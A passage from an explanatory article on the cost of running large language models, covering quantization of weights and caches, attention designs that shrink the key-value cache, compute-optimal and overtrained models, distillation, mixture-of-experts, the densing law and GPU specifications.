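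Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that such costs can be large at first but doubts that they last, because the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that bigger tasks take more tokens, so it makes more sense to compare a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same work. If a model costs ten times as much to run on a job that would take a person ten times as long, it is no less competitive than before.

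## Storing weights and caches in fewer bytes

Quantization means storing each of a model's numbers in fewer bits. GPT-3's weights take 350 GB at two bytes per parameter. At one byte, they would take half the memory, and chips could read them in half the time. The KV cache has shrunk even more than the weights, mainly because developers changed how attention works.

### Choosing a scale and rounding

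*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes the most common method. For example, to store weights as 8-bit whole numbers from −127 to 127, the software finds the largest absolute value in a group of weights and chooses a scale that turns this value into 127. It multiplies every weight in the group by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result. When the model runs, the software divides by the scale to recover approximate weights.

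In the example below, the largest of four weights is 2.54, so the 8-bit scale is 127 ÷ 2.54 = 50. Four-bit numbers run only from −7 to 7, so the 4-bit scale is 7 ÷ 2.54, or about 2.76.

| Original weight | Stored in 8 bits | Recovered | Stored in 4 bits | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.413 | 21 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.36 |
| −1.272 | −64 | −1.28 | −4 | −1.45 |
| 0.068 | 3 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.54 | 127 | 2.54 | 7 | 2.54 |

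At 8 bits, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.01. At 4 bits, the possible values are 0.36 apart and the smallest weight rounds to zero. The software also has to store the scale, but a 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights adds only an eighth of a bit per weight.

Storing GPT-3's weights in fewer bits would reduce the number of chips needed and speed up replies. The speeds below are upper limits for one user with a short text, on the server with eight 80 GB A100s from the earlier examples.

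| Bits per weight | GPT-3's weights | 80 GB A100s needed to hold them | Time for eight A100s to read them | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 350 GB | 5 | 21.5 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 175 GB | 3 | 10.7 ms | 93 |
| 4 | 87.5 GB | 2 | 5.4 ms | 187 |
| 3 | 65.6 GB | 1 | 4.0 ms | 249 |

At 8 bits, GPT-3 would have fitted on the first DGX A100 server with 145 GB to spare.

Smaller weights speed up a model most when few people are using it. If the chip converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, the arithmetic takes as long as before. An A100's critical batch size then falls from about 150 requests with 16-bit weights to about 38 with 4-bit weights. In larger batches, arithmetic already limits the speed, so smaller weights save memory but little time.

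### Outliers in large models

One extreme value can make the rounding of all the others much less accurate. If the largest number in the example were 50.8 instead of 2.54, the 8-bit scale would drop to 2.5. The other three numbers would come back as 0.40, −1.20 and 0, about as inaccurate as at 4 bits.

Dettmers and colleagues found values this extreme in the lists of numbers that large models use to represent tokens. LLM.int8() rounds these lists too, so that the chip can do most of the multiplication in 8 bits. The extreme values were up to 20 times as large as the rest. In smaller models they appeared in about a quarter of the layers, but at around 6.7 billion parameters they appeared in every layer.

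Rounding can raise a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A perplexity of 12 is about as bad as guessing among 12 equally likely tokens. Simple 8-bit rounding raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, which is worse than that of an unrounded model a tenth of its size.

Giving each token's list its own scale did not solve the problem, because the outliers sit at the same few positions in nearly every list. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 outliers in one text, all at six positions. Setting those positions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random values raised it by about 0.1%.

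LLM.int8() therefore does the multiplications for the outlier positions in 16 bits and the other 99.9% in 8 bits. This brought the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity back to 12.45 and cut BLOOM's memory use by a factor of 1.96. Dettmers and colleagues report that BLOOM's overall speed stayed roughly the same, because handling two number formats takes extra work.

### GPTQ at 4 and 3 bits

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounded only the weights, but to far fewer bits. Their method tries to keep each layer's output the same, even if individual weights change a lot. It chooses rounded weights that minimise:

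error = sum of (original output − output with rounded weights)²

Suppose a layer multiplies each of two inputs by a weight of 0.4 and adds the results. If both inputs are always 1, the output is 0.8. If the weights must be whole numbers, ordinary rounding turns both weights into 0, so the output is also 0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0 and adds the missing 0.4 to the second, which becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. The output is then 1, which is off by 0.2 instead of 0.8.

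A real layer has thousands of inputs that are only partly related. GPTQ measures how they vary together on 128 passages of web text, then uses this to compensate for each rounding error by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded. An earlier method chose the best rounding order for each row of weights separately, which would have taken far too long for a large model. Frantar and colleagues found that using the same order for all rows worked almost as well. With further shortcuts, one A100 could quantize a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours.

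They tested the method on OPT-175B:

| Weights of OPT-175B | Perplexity with ordinary rounding | Perplexity with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8.34 (no rounding) | 8.34 (no rounding) |
| 4 bits | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 3 bits | 7,300 | 8.68 |

Ordinary rounding to 4 bits made the model worse than an unrounded 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 10.13 (lower is better), and rounding to 3 bits made it unusable. GPTQ lost very little quality at either precision, and using a separate scale for every 128 weights improved its 3-bit score to 8.45.

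The 3-bit weights took about 63 GB and the cache for a full-length conversation took another 9 GB, so one 80 GB A100 could run a model that needed five at 16 bits. The model also ran about 3.25 times as fast. On the A6000, a cheaper GPU with slower memory, the number of chips needed fell from eight to two and the time per token fell from 589 to 130 milliseconds, a 4.5-fold speedup. Both speedups are below the theoretical maximum of 5.3, partly because the chip has to convert the weights back before using them.

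### Four-bit formats and models trained for them

Newer chips can do the arithmetic itself in fewer bits. NVIDIA's H100 multiplies 8-bit floating-point numbers directly, and the later Blackwell chips also multiply 4-bit ones. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8-bit numbers, which halves the memory for weights (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). V3's 671 billion parameters take about 671 GB at 8 bits, instead of 1.3 TB at 16 bits.

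A 4-bit floating-point number has only 16 possible codes, so small groups of weights need their own scales. *Attn-QAT* (2026) describes two formats:

| Format | Weights sharing a scale | Type of scale | Bits per weight, including the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4, an open standard | 32 | 8 bits, powers of two only | 4.25 |
| NVFP4, from NVIDIA | 16 | 8 bits, finer steps | 4.5 |

Small groups also limit the damage from an outlier, which can spoil only the 15 or 31 numbers that share its scale.

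OpenAI used MXFP4 for most of the weights in gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 117 billion parameters for the larger model, which would take 234 GB at 16 bits each. The actual file is about 65 GB, so the model fits on one 80 GB GPU. The smaller model runs in 16 GB of memory, which some consumer machines have.

OpenAI applied the 4-bit format during the last stage of training, rather than simply rounding a finished model, so that the model could adjust to it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how this method, called quantization-aware training, works. The training software keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each weight but runs the model with the rounded version. It then corrects the precise copy as if no rounding had taken place. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that still work well after rounding.

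DeepSeek used 4-bit numbers for most of the weights in V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Storing all of them at 4.25 bits each would take about 0.85 TB, instead of 3.2 TB at 16 bits. The smaller format reduces how much data must be stored and read, but it does not speed up V4's arithmetic on existing chips, because multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one takes as long as multiplying two 8-bit numbers.

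### Where accuracy breaks down

Perplexity can fail to reveal problems with long reasoning. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all rounded after training. Storing only the weights in 4 bits, or everything in 8, largely preserved accuracy. More aggressive rounding seriously damaged the smallest model, shown here on 500 competition-style mathematics problems. AWQ, another rounding method, protects the weights that matter most.

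| Version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Correct | Average reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 tokens |
| 4-bit weights, cache and intermediate results | 66.4% | 8,000 tokens |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens |

In 139 of its 265 errors, the 3-bit AWQ model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Rounding had the largest effect where the original model's prediction of the next word was already uncertain, and at those points the rounded model produced words such as "wait" and "but" more often. Making such words less likely shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average across the models tested, usually without lowering accuracy. The rounded weights therefore still held at least some of the ability that seemed lost.

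Larger models lose much less accuracy at 3 bits. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 percentage points on average with 3-bit AWQ. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a hard mathematics contest, where 3-bit AWQ lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 77% to 20% and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 87% to 73%. The contest has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little, but the smaller model's fall from 23 correct answers to 6 is too large to be chance.

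Longer reasoning can also cancel the gain in speed. Lian and colleagues measured 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second with 4-bit weights, but the 4-billion-parameter model wrote more, so it took 292 seconds to finish one set of reasoning tasks, compared with 285 at 16 bits. Careful 4-bit methods lengthened the larger model's reasoning by 4% to 14% on average, while ordinary rounding lengthened it by 43%.

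The evidence supports storing weights in 4 bits for large models, particularly those trained for that precision, but not in 3 bits for small reasoning models. Rounding the weights, intermediate results and cache all to 4 bits is harder. *ReQAT* (2026) cites earlier work in which even quantization-aware training was unstable or of limited help when all three had 4 bits. Claims of still lower precision need checking against the file size, since one "2-bit" model in *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) takes up 7.23 bits per weight once its lookup tables are included.

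### Sharing keys and values between heads

Rounding can shrink the cache too, but developers saved more by storing fewer numbers. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 attention heads, each with its own keys and values, which take 4.7 MB per token across all layers. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed multi-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. For a model of GPT-3's shape, this would shrink the cache 96-fold, to 49 KB per token.

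Shazeer tested multi-query attention on a small translation model with eight heads. The time to generate each token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while the score on a standard measure of translation quality fell from 26.7 to 26.5. Giving the model one head instead of eight lowered the score to 25.8. Google later used multi-query attention in PaLM to keep the model's cache small.

Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, found a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which several groups of heads each share one set of keys and values. They compared the methods on an 11-billion-parameter Google model:

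| Attention | Time per sample | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every head | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| Eight groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| One shared set | 0.24 s | 46.6 |

Models with eight groups ran almost as fast as multi-query models and lost almost no quality. Grouping also suits tensor parallelism, because when eight chips split a layer, each can hold one group's cache, whereas a single shared cache would have to be copied to every chip. Multi-query models were also sometimes unstable in training, a problem that grouped models did not appear to have.

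Developers can convert an existing model to either method. Ainslie and colleagues averaged the old heads' key and value weights, then trained the model further using 5% of its original training compute. At Li's estimate of GPT-3's training cost, 5% would be about $230,000.

With grouped heads, the memory formula becomes:

cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

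*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 80 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers, needs 328 KB of cache per token. That is a fourteenth of what GPT-3 needs. But texts have become much longer. A conversation of 128,000 tokens still takes 42 GB, and a million tokens would take 328 GB.

### Compressing the cache itself

DeepSeek uses a different method, called latent attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how each layer compresses a token's keys and values into one short list of numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values for every head. The cache holds only this list and a small extra key for the token's position. Zhao and colleagues put the total for V3 at 70 KB per token, or 576 numbers in each of 61 layers. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which uses grouped-query attention,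 needs 516 KB.

V4 also merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, which makes the cache smaller. Some layers merge every four entries into one, then use a quick search to find the merged entries most relevant to the current token. They read only those entries, a method called sparse attention. The search reduces reading and arithmetic but not storage, because a later token may need an entry that this one skipped. Other layers merge 128 entries at a time and read all the merged entries. Every layer also keeps the entries for the most recent tokens unmerged, since they usually matter most.

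*Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) lists the memory use of a V4 model with 21 layers of the first kind and 20 of the second. Its figures come to about 6.9 KB per token at 16 bits. DeepSeek stores most of the cache at 8 bits, which nearly halves the total.

In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cut the cache to 890 bytes per token. Only four of the model's 40 layers create long-range cache entries, and most of the others reuse them. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. An entry has 512 numbers of 4 bits each, plus scales and a search key, for a total of 356 bytes:

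2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token

| Model | Method | Cache per token | Times smaller than GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Separate keys and values for 96 heads | 4.7 MB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | Eight groups | 516 KB | 9 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Eight groups | 328 KB | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent attention | 70 KB | 67 |
| GPT-3's shape, hypothetical | One shared set | 49 KB | 96 |
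| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Merged tokens, mostly 8-bit | About 3.6 KB | About 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Merged tokens, shared between layers, 4-bit | 890 bytes | 5,300 |

The cache for a million tokens in V4.1-Flash takes 0.89 GB, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 needed for 2,048 tokens. The figures exclude the cache for recent, unmerged tokens, which does not grow with the text.

The effect of this compression on quality is less clear. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash, but V4.1-Flash also has almost twice as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the smaller cache. DeepSeek found that 4-bit storage was safe for the long-range cache, but kept the cache entries for recent tokens in 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding.

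Linear attention designs such as Lightning Attention, and the related Mamba-2, replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, so an extra token adds no memory. The drawback is that the summary has to hold everything the model may later need, however long the text is.

### The same server with both savings

For GPT-3, shrinking the cache would have mattered more than shrinking the weights. The server with eight 80 GB A100s has room for about 30 full-length conversations. Storing the weights in 4 bits would raise that to 57, while keeping them at 16 bits and using eight key-value groups would raise it to 360. Both changes together would raise it to about 690.

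The two changes together would also remove the limit that kept the arithmetic units mostly idle. Each conversation would add 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic to a step and 0.05 milliseconds of cache reading, down from 0.59. At about 60 conversations, the arithmetic would take as long as all the reading. A step would then last 8.4 milliseconds, and a million tokens would cost about $1.25, compared with $13 for 24 conversations on the original model. Communication between the chips, a minor addition before, would now matter more, because the 3 milliseconds of all-reduces in each step would raise the cost to about $1.70.

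## Getting the same ability from smaller and sparser models

Quantization and smaller caches reduce the computing resources needed to run a model of a given size. Developers have also learned to get the same ability from fewer parameters, or from a model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. By early 2023, a 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests for which both had scores.

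### Why the models of 2020 to 2022 were so large

Training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size mattered more than the amount of training text. In their experiments, larger models learned more from each token, so the best use of a given amount of compute was to train a very large model and stop long before it had learned all it could. By their rule, ten times as much compute should go to a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

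Developers followed this approach. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion, but their developers trained each on only 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models. In one set of experiments, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, giving the smaller models more text. The smallest models had too few parameters to do well and the largest had too little text, so the best size for each budget was in between. As the budget grew, the best size and the best amount of text grew at almost the same rate. With ten times as much compute, the best model would therefore be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

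Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate schedule, which is fixed in advance and makes large adjustments to the parameters early in training and smaller ones later. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took results from partway through long runs, when the adjustments were still large. Those results were worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have given, which distorted the comparison between making a model larger and training it on more text. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues', and many had under 100 million parameters.

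### Chinchilla against Gopher

Gopher's training budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets, so Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule at full scale. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, which has four times as many parameters.

Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks.

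Chinchilla also needs much less memory and computation to run than Gopher. At 16 bits, its weights take 140 GB instead of 560 GB, so they fit on two 80 GB A100s instead of seven. Each token needs a quarter of the arithmetic. The cache is half the size because Chinchilla has the same number of layers as Gopher but half as many attention heads.

This comparison involved only one pair of large models. Chinchilla's larger training set also had more chances to include test questions, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of predicting text than on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they considered such leaks less of a concern. The gains on those two benchmarks are too broad for leaked questions to be a likely explanation.

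The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two. Under the rule, training compute for a model with N parameters equals 6 × N × 20N, or 120 × N², so GPT-3's training compute would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. That model's weights would have fit on two 80 GB A100s, while GPT-3's needed five. Much of GPT-3's hardware requirement came from a mistaken view of how to divide training compute between model size and data.

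### LLaMA and deliberate overtraining

Hoffmann and colleagues' rule finds the best model for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running it. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLaMA* that a company serving a model to many people should care more about the running cost. A large model may be cheapest to train to a given level of ability, but a smaller one trained for longer will eventually cost less overall. The rule calls for training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, yet the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was still improving after a trillion.

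Touvron and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, or 77 per parameter. It beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both had scores, and GPT-3 won the other two by about one point each. The largest gap was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where LLaMA-13B scored 78.1% and GPT-3 60.5%. LLaMA-13B also did slightly better on two reading tests from English exams for Chinese schools. GPT-3's scores came from its developers' own paper, so differences in testing may explain some of the narrow results.

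LLaMA-13B runs on a single V100, while GPT-3 needed at least eleven. LLaMA-13B's weights take 26 GB at 16 bits, and the cache for 2,048 tokens adds 1.7 GB, so both fit in the chip's 32 GB of memory. Training LLaMA-13B took a quarter as much compute as training GPT-3.

Later developers trained models much further past 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models deliberately overtrained, meaning that the developer accepts less efficient training to get a model that takes little compute to run. The table applies the 6N rule and two bytes per parameter to several models.

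| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, 10²³ FLOP | Weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 | 350 GB |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 | 560 GB |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 | 1,060 GB |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 | 140 GB |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 | 0.8 | 26 GB |
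| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 | 16 GB |

Llama 3 8B took more than twice as much compute to train as GPT-3, but it needs less than a twentieth of the arithmetic per token.

### Adding up a model's lifetime compute

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this reasoning into a formula. They add the compute for training to the compute for every token the model will ever process for users:

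lifetime compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens served

The developer then looks for the combination of size and training text that reaches the desired quality at the lowest total.

In Sardana and colleagues' main example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained by Hoffmann and colleagues' method, and expects to process 2 trillion tokens for users. They calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text would match that quality and save 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total compute for training and inference. The inference figures below come from the formula, and the approximate figures for training compute and total compute are derived from the saving.

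| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | About 4.8 × 10²² FLOP | About 5.5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Processing 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Total | About 10.0 × 10²² FLOP | About 8.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The smaller model takes about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP more to train but uses 12 billion fewer FLOP for each token served, so it recovers the extra training compute after roughly 600 billion tokens. A popular service reaches that total quickly, though a research model with few users never would. DeepSeek processed 776 billion tokens on the one day for which it published figures, although more than two fifths of them came from its cache.

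Counting FLOP understates the benefit, because a chip generating replies leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. Sardana and colleagues also calculated the cost in dollars, assuming that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and reading prompts but only 1% in generating replies. For a 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens, the penalty for following the Chinchilla rule was 1.3% in FLOP but 36% in dollars. The 1% assumption is pessimistic for a busy service, where the earlier estimates were 9% to 17% of peak speed, so the real penalty probably lies between 1.3% and 36%.

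To use the formula, the developer also has to forecast demand, since they must choose the model's size before knowing how many people will use it. The formula also assumes that training on more text keeps improving the model. Sardana and colleagues checked this by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, in one case on 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving, but at extreme ratios they improved more slowly than Hoffmann and colleagues' equation predicts. Matching a larger model therefore takes more text than the equation suggests, and the savings are somewhat smaller.

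### Learning from a larger model

Distillation is another way to improve a small model. A large model, called the teacher, supplies answers that a smaller student learns to imitate. Suppose a training text contains "She poured the milk into her cup". In ordinary training, the student learns only that "cup" came next. A teacher might give "cup" a probability of 40%, "coffee" 25% and "tea" 15%. By learning to match these probabilities, the student also learns which other words would have made sense.

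In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured when distillation is worth doing. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and compared the students with models of the same size trained on text alone. Distillation was more efficient if a suitable teacher already existed and the student's training budget was not too large. The budget at which this advantage disappeared was higher for larger students. With enough text, ordinary training did at least as well.

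According to Busbridge and colleagues, a company that needs only one small model should not train a teacher just for that purpose. The teacher also has to run on the student's training text to produce its probabilities. Training a 7-billion-parameter student takes 42 billion FLOP per token, and running a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes another 140 billion. This extra computation is easier to justify for a company that already sells the large model or can use the same teacher for several students.

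Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher improved, the student eventually got worse, because the teacher's predictions became too hard for it to imitate. They attribute this to a gap in how well the two models can learn, which depends on more than their sizes. This limits how far a developer can shrink a frontier model by distilling it into a smaller one.

These experiments measured how well the student models predicted ordinary web text. They did not cover another common practice, in which a small model trains on worked solutions or conversations written by a large model.

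### Using only part of the model for each token

In most of its layers, a mixture-of-experts model has many small feedforward blocks, called experts, in place of one large one. A small grid of weights, the router, gives every expert a score for the current token. The software runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, counting those with higher scores more heavily. It selects experts separately for each token and in each layer, so the next token may go to different ones. The router learns how to score experts during training, along with the rest of the model, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts.

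A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. They determine how much arithmetic the token requires, while the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The table compares it at 8 bits per weight with two hypothetical dense models.

| | Dense, 37 billion | DeepSeek-V3 | Dense, 671 billion |
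|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per token | 74 billion FLOP | 74 billion FLOP | 1,342 billion FLOP |
| Memory for weights | 37 GB | 671 GB | 671 GB |
| 80 GB chips needed to hold them | 1 | 9 | 9 |

V3 does far less arithmetic per token than GPT-3, but its weights take nearly twice as much memory, even though each weight is stored in half as many bytes. The weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would fill eleven 80 GB chips even at about 4 bits per weight.

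A large batch, like those on DeepSeek's servers, uses almost all the weights, so every expert has to stay in fast memory. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and each token uses four of them, chosen at random. One token uses 6% of the experts, eight tokens together use about 40%, and 32 tokens use about 87%. In practice, some experts are chosen more often than others, so the other chips may have to wait for those that hold the busiest experts.

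In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of running open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, using prices up to November 2025. Dense models were cheapest at the lowest levels of accuracy, but they levelled off at about 60% correct. Above that, mixture-of-experts models gave the best results for the money. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that experts stop being useful below a certain size, and that routing and communication add too much overhead in small installations. They also warn that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so better training data may explain part of their lead.

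The idle parameters do seem to add knowledge, since an expert that isn't used for one token can still hold facts that are useful for another. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from famous facts to very obscure ones. Among mixture-of-experts models, total size explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active size explained only 41%.

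### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability is falling. They define a model's density as:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ the model's actual parameters

They first trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They used the results to fit a formula for how well a reference model of any size would predict the correct answers to benchmark questions. They then used finished models to estimate how this kind of prediction translates into test scores. This let them work backwards from any model's score to the size of an equally good reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

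A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. MiniCPM-3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, has a density of about 3, so it scores about as well as a reference model with 12 billion. The original LLaMA models have densities below 0.1. Across 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

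*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls to about one-eleventh each year.

The trend describes only the densest model at each date, and applying it to every size would be a mistake. Doing so would imply that, after 26 months, a model with about 76 million parameters could match one with 13 billion. The models near the top in the 2024 study had 4 and 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about models that small.

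Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the gain to more and better training text, noting that LLaMA was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the 6N rule, training Llama 3 8B took about nine times as much compute as training LLaMA-13B. Part of the densing law therefore reflects the deliberate overtraining that Sardana and colleagues recommend, in which the developer uses more compute in training so that each user's request needs less.

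Xiao and colleagues also measured the density of five small models that developers had made from larger ones by distillation, in some cases after removing parts of the original. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. They suspect that the others had too little training after being shrunk. A less dense model can still be the cheaper choice for an easy task, but these results don't support the idea that distillation usually packs more ability into each parameter.

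### What the benchmarks leave out

Density is calculated from test scores, so it is only as reliable as they are. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune their models to popular benchmarks and that test questions can end up in training data. Either would make newer models look denser than they are. The researchers also develop the MiniCPM models, which rank near the top in density, and they trained their reference models on MiniCPM's data. They say the growth rate of density depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

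Bojie Li raises a more basic objection, which is that a model has to store any fact it can't work out, such as the founding year of an obscure university. A better training method can teach a small model to reason or follow instructions more efficiently, but it can't remove this need for storage. Earlier research that Li cites puts a model's capacity at 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold at most 1.75 GB of facts.

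Across 100 open-weight models, scores on Li's questions rose by 0.13 percentage points a month for models of a given size, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran an earlier version of the study and found serious faults. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and a scoring error had greatly inflated Li's estimates of the size of commercial models. The lack of improvement over time still held up in every check they made. They disagree with Li's claim to have disproved the densing law, which concerns broader abilities. They argue, more convincingly, that small models have become much better at using the facts they store, but don't store many more rare facts than earlier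 models of the same size. A small model can retrieve facts from documents instead, but it then has longer prompts to process.

Parameter counts also don't reflect how many tokens a model generates. A 7-billion-parameter model that needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem does as much arithmetic as a 70-billion-parameter model that needs 1,000. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future versions of their measure should count inference FLOP instead of parameters. Gundlach and colleagues, who included the number of tokens, estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given score about threefold a year, far less than the elevenfold yearly fall in parameters.

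Large models have been improving too. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compared open-weight models by parameter count and found that the gap between small models and the best ones seemed steady or growing, although they considered the data inconclusive.

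## How chips and the links between them have improved

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which began shipping in 2026, has nine times the memory and 21 times the memory bandwidth of the V100 from 2018. Two Rubin chips can hold the weights of GPT-3 at 16 bits, which needed eleven V100s.

The table lists the main NVIDIA datacenter GPUs since then and one of Google's TPUs for comparison. Arithmetic speed is in trillions of operations per second.

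| Chip | Year | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic at 16 bits | Arithmetic at 8 or 4 bits | Power | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2018 | 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 125 | — | 300 W | $0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 312 | 624 (8-bit) | 400 W | $1.50 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 700 W | $4.50 |
| B200 | 2024 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 2,250 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 1,000 W | $8.50 |
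| B300 | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2,500 | 15,000 (4-bit) | 1,400 W | $9.50 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 2,300 W | — |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 2,307 | 4,614 (8-bit) | — | — |

The specifications come from the chips' makers, except for Rubin's power, which comes from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*. The rents are not a consistent series, because the first two are low long-term rates that Erdil used in 2025, while the other three are on-demand prices from October 2026 at Nebius, which rents out GPUs.

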